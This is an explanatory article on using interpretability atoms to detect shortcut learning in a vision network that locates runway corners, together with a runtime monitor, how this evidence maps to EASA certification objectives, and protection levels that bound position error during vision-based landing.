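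Researchers have deliberately put such shortcuts in training images. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a training set in which every bird appears against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, so a network can tell birds from dogs by the background alone. In *MiMu* (2025), transformer networks trained with misleading backgrounds and tested on random backgrounds did worse than those trained with misleading watermarks and tested on random watermarks. An ordinary test set contains the same coincidences as the training set, so a network that uses them scores well.

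Valentin and colleagues look for shortcuts in their corner-finding network by examining the values inside it, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They test whether the network represents the structure of the scene ("content") separately from the incidental look of the image ("style"), and whether it mostly uses the content. They do not try to explain every calculation.

### From patches to atoms

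The network is a vision transformer, which divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 square patches and computes 384 numbers for each, called the patch's embedding. To find one runway corner, the network multiplies each embedding by a set of weights to get a score, and a softmax turns the 256 scores into shares. The predicted corner is the average of the patch centres, weighted by these shares. If two patches centred 105 and 119 pixels from the left edge have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the predicted corner is 109.2 pixels from that edge.

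This last stage has only 4 × 384 = 1,536 weights for all four corners. That is too few for much processing, so the embeddings must already contain the information that locates the runway.

A single number in an embedding seldom has a clear meaning. Valentin and colleagues therefore assume that each concept corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of all 384 numbers, and that an embedding z is a sum of a few such directions:

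z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Each direction d is an "atom", and x is its strength in that patch. At most eight of the 512 strengths can be nonzero. For example, a patch at the near end of a hazy runway might combine a strong atom for threshold markings with a weak one for haze, although the method does not name the atoms.

The K-SVD algorithm finds the atoms by repeating two steps. It holds the atoms fixed and chooses up to eight that best rebuild each embedding, then adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error. Valentin and colleagues ran it on about 237,000 embeddings from 47,472 test images, mostly from the patches with the largest shares. The atoms accounted for over 90% of the variance in a held-out batch of these embeddings. They then applied the same atoms to all 12 million patches, most of which show background, but did not report how much of the variance the atoms accounted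 for across that full set.

### Sorting the atoms and weighing them

The images come from four of the generators in LARD 2.0, which show the same kind of scene in different visual styles. For each atom, Valentin and colleagues compute the share of patches in each source on which the atom is active. They then divide the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. Two invented atoms show the extremes:

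| | X-Plane | Google Earth | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in all sources | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.07 |
| Active in one source | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.73 |

The half of the atoms with the lowest ratios counts as content and the other half as style. To check this split, the researchers displayed the patches that most strongly activate four atoms of each type. The content atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the style atoms to textures and rendering artefacts. These eight examples were partly curated, so they do not show how many of the other 504 atoms are as easy to interpret.

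The label "content" is misleading because it applies to any atom that is equally common in all four sources, even if the atom has nothing to do with the runway. Taxiways appear in all four, so an atom for taxiways would probably count as content, and the taxiway shortcut would pass the check. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that atoms that respond to clear skies would also count as content if all four sources show clear skies. The method is therefore better at detecting reliance on one generator's style than at detecting reliance on the background.

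The next step measures how much the network relies on each atom:

reliance = ‖Wd‖ × average of |x|

W contains the 1,536 weights of the last stage, so the first factor measures how strongly the atom affects the corner scores. The second factor multiplies how often the atom is active by its average strength when active. An atom with an effect of 2 that is active on 5% of patches with an average strength of 3 has a reliance of 2 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.3. One with an effect of 0.5 that is active on 20% of patches with an average strength of 1 has a reliance of 0.1. If these were the only two atoms, the first would have 75% of the total reliance.

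Over five training runs, content atoms accounted for 82% of the total reliance, with a spread of 5 percentage points. The share was similar for a version without pretraining, at 80% with a spread of 4 points, but that version is much less accurate. Valentin and colleagues point out that the measure therefore does not explain the difference in accuracy.

Reliance may also be a poor measure of influence. Softmax gives the same output when all 256 scores rise equally, so an atom that is equally active on every patch could have a high reliance without moving the corners at all. Content atoms may also be active more often, which would give them a large share even if the weights in W were random. Valentin and colleagues report no random-weight baseline. They leave the more direct test, removing atoms one at a time and measuring the effect, to future work.

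Developers can also alter the image. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests networks on clothing pictures that show either only the object on a plain background or only the misleading cue. For a landing network, a developer could cover the runway and leave its surroundings visible. If the network still places the runway's corners within a few pixels of their true positions, it must be using the surroundings. The cover should not be runway-shaped, because its outline would reveal the corners. Poor results on a runway against plain grey would be harder to interpret, because the network might fail only because the image looks strange.

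### Runway or no runway

Valentin and colleagues also use the atoms for a runtime monitor meant to reject images that lack the features the network needs. To test it, they cut two kinds of 224 × 224 window from the same images. One kind contains the whole runway, and the other excludes all four runway corners, so the network cannot do its task. Both kinds have similar surroundings, so the windows are harder to tell apart by general appearance.

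The monitor works as follows:

1. It averages the patch embeddings, using the network's own shares as weights, so that the patches that determine the corners count most.
2. It splits this average into at most eight atoms and notes which are active, ignoring their strengths.
3. It adds up a positive weight β for each active atom and a negative starting value b, and converts the sum into a probability that the image is usable.

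With a starting value of −3, an image with no relevant atoms has a 5% probability of being usable. Two active atoms with weights of 2 and 1.5 raise it to 62%. No atom can lower the probability, so the monitor classifies an image as usable only if relevant atoms are active. A penalty on the weights during training sets most of them to zero.

At one setting of this penalty, the monitor kept 34 of the 512 atoms, with a spread of 6 over five runs. Its AUROC was 0.96, with a spread of 0.01. Of the atoms it kept, 78% were content atoms, with a spread of 8 percentage points, compared with the 50% expected from random selection.

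An AUROC of 0.96 is good for such a simple monitor but modest for an aircraft. If the scores for both kinds of window followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor that rejected 1% of usable images would catch only about 56% of unusable ones. The test also covers just one type of failure, in which an earlier stage crops the wrong part of the picture. It does not show whether the monitor would detect glare or a closed runway with painted crosses. About seven of the 34 atoms are style atoms, so the look of a particular generator can add to the evidence for a runway. The experiment included no images from a real camera, which might not activate those atoms.

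### Which objectives the evidence could support

EASA uses "situation representation" to mean the information about the environment, the system and the user that an AI system collects to work with a person as a team. Valentin and colleagues present their work as evidence for EASA's objectives on situation representation, including HF-01 and HF-03. But EASA wrote these objectives for systems that collaborate with people, which a network that only outputs four corners does not do.

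EXP-02 and EXP-03 are a better match. Under these, the applicant identifies what developers, authorities and investigators need explained, and chooses methods to explain it. EASA wants the explanations to help detect residual bias and show the absence of unintended behaviour. An atom with high reliance that responds to one generator's textures would be a sign of such bias. Developers could then find the images that activate it and correct the data, which would also help with the data checks under DM-07.

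The developer can use the atoms to choose robustness tests for LM-13. If the network relies heavily on threshold markings, the developer should test it on runways with worn paint. The evidence for LM-13 would still have to come from the network's errors in those tests. The runtime monitor could help detect unfamiliar inputs under DA-02, but so far only images without the intended runway.

### Bounding the position error

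A network can also recognise the runway but misplace one of its corners. Valentin and colleagues plan to combine their monitor with protection levels, which satellite navigation already uses. A protection level is an upper bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability, even with an undetected fault. The system compares it with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation. If the protection level exceeds this limit, the system reports that it is unavailable, and the crew rely on other instruments.

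The method in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) starts with a consistency check adapted from satellite receivers. The four runway corners provide eight coordinates, more than the six needed to determine the aircraft's position and attitude. The computer finds the position and attitude that fit best, calculates where the known runway corners would then appear, and compares these points with the network's output. It scales each difference by the network's uncertainty for that corner. When the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones.

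The check fails when all the corners are wrong in the same way. If all four are ten pixels too far right, they look almost exactly like the view from an aircraft with its nose slightly further left, so the computer finds a good fit.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, supply the missing bound:

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

Here σ is the ordinary uncertainty in one quantity, such as the distance to the runway, and k scales it to give a bound that holds with the required probability. The term λ is the fault size at which the check's probability of missing the fault is the largest permitted, and g converts λ into metres for the most harmful corner and direction.

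In their example, the permitted risk is 10⁻⁵, and half of it is allotted to faults. Each corner is faulty with a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the probability that one of the four is faulty is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The check can therefore miss at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ / (4 × 10⁻⁴) = 1.25% of faults. With a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, λ is about 7 and k is about 4.6.

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with random errors of one pixel. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the protection level along the track exceeded 700 metres, which is far too large to be useful for landing. When other instruments supplied the aircraft's attitude, the along-track level fell below 140 metres, and the levels were about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height. At 1 kilometre, adding points along the runway edges to increase the total from four to 20 reduced the along-track level from over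 400 metres to about 32, even without attitude data from other instruments.

The method assumes a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ and independent faults at different corners. With only four corners and an unknown attitude, it can cover only one faulty corner at a time. Suppose the network picks the wrong one of two parallel runways in one image in 10,000. All four corners are then wrong at once, and this error alone carries ten times the permitted risk. If the runways are the same size, the corners fit perfectly, and the atom monitor would probably accept the image too because it shows a real runway. An applicant would need to compare the result with another source of position.

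### Whether the atoms are real

Valentin and colleagues list several gaps in their evidence. Nobody has formally specified which atoms should count as content for a landing task, or analysed how completely the dictionary of 512 atoms covers what the network represents. The variance the dictionary leaves out could include something that moves the corners. They also have not tested whether the atoms stay the same when the network is retrained. Their five runs gave similar totals, but five different sets of atoms could also produce similar totals. If the atoms do change, an authority that had approved one set might have to start again after every update.

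Sparse autoencoders, a related method, use a small neural network to find the atoms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained them several times on the same language model, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. In one case with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. The landing study uses K-SVD and far fewer atoms, so this percentage does not apply to it, but its atoms could also differ between runs even if the landing network is not retrained.

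Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually, but groups of them span directions that recur across seeds. If this also holds for landing networks, an authority could assess groups of atoms instead of single ones. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a change in training that makes the features more stable. Such claims need careful checking, since *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces the apparent stability of an earlier remedy to starting both runs from the same points.

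Stability would not answer a more basic criticism, which is that partly random autoencoders score about as well as trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how interpretable the features were, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a property of the input from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing features to change the model's behaviour.

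The landing study relies on similar evidence, namely that people can interpret the atoms and that a classifier works with a few of them. Repeating the runway test with 512 random directions in place of the atoms would test whether the result depends on the atoms. If the AUROC stayed near 0.96, the result would still show that the embeddings contain enough information to recognise a runway, but it would no longer support the claim that K-SVD had found the features the network uses.
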